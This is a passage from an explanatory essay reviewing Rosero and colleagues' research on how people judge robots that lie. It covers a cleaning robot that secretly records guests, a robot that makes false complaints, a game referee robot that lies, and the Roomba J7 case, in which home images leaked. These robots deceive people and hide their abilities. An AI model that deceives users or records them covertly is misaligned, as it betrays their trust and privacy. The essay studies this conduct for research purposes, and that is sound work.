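Rosero and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the recording as a betrayal, as Danaher's account of hidden abilities would imply. But a guest has no thick relation with a cleaning robot, so Alex's case is closer to the café robot's, which Danaher does not count as betrayal. The loss of privacy more easily explains the strong disapproval. Researchers could test this by comparing people's reactions to the robot with their reactions to an ordinary hidden camera in the same house.

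Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. About 80 percent of those who read about the recording named someone. Of these, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and only 16 the programmer or maker. For the other two stories, more than three quarters named nobody else. AIhub's summary of who got the blame is therefore too broad, since readers also disapproved of the robot's complaints but few thought that anyone else had been deceptive. The question was also about who had deceived, which is not quite the same as who deserved the blame.

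People may blame a machine less than they would blame a person. Rosero and colleagues describe an experiment in which students received harsh, unsympathetic feedback while studying for an exam. The students blamed an AI agent they thought someone had programmed in advance less than an avatar they thought a person was controlling live. Kneer, by contrast, found that people blamed lying robots about as much as lying humans. The two results do not directly conflict, because harsh feedback can be honest.

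Rosero and colleagues recount a real case from *MIT Technology Review* that resembles Alex's story. Test versions of the Roomba J7 robot vacuum took pictures inside people's homes, including some of children and one of someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures as training data, and some of the images leaked to social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people had agreed to the recording in their user agreements. Rosero and colleagues argue that such agreements can subject people to deception they would not really accept.

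### Reading about a lie and being deceived

Readers of the stories learn at once that the robot is lying and what it hides, but people who meet a robot may never notice, or may notice only when something goes wrong. The stories also gave a reason for each lie or enough background to suggest one, whereas Nico gave its opponents neither. Rosero and colleagues therefore recommend repeating their work with videos and live robots.

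After learning the truth about Vázquez's referee, the students were more willing to accept lying by the robot they had played with than by robots in general, and they wanted to play again just as much as before. This is limited evidence that opinion surveys may overstate how much people would mind, because the 24 students may have been tolerant only because they lost nothing more than a few rounds of whack-a-mole. A secret recording or a false promise of safety would have far more serious consequences, and researchers could not ethically test some of these lies on people who were unaware of the risk.
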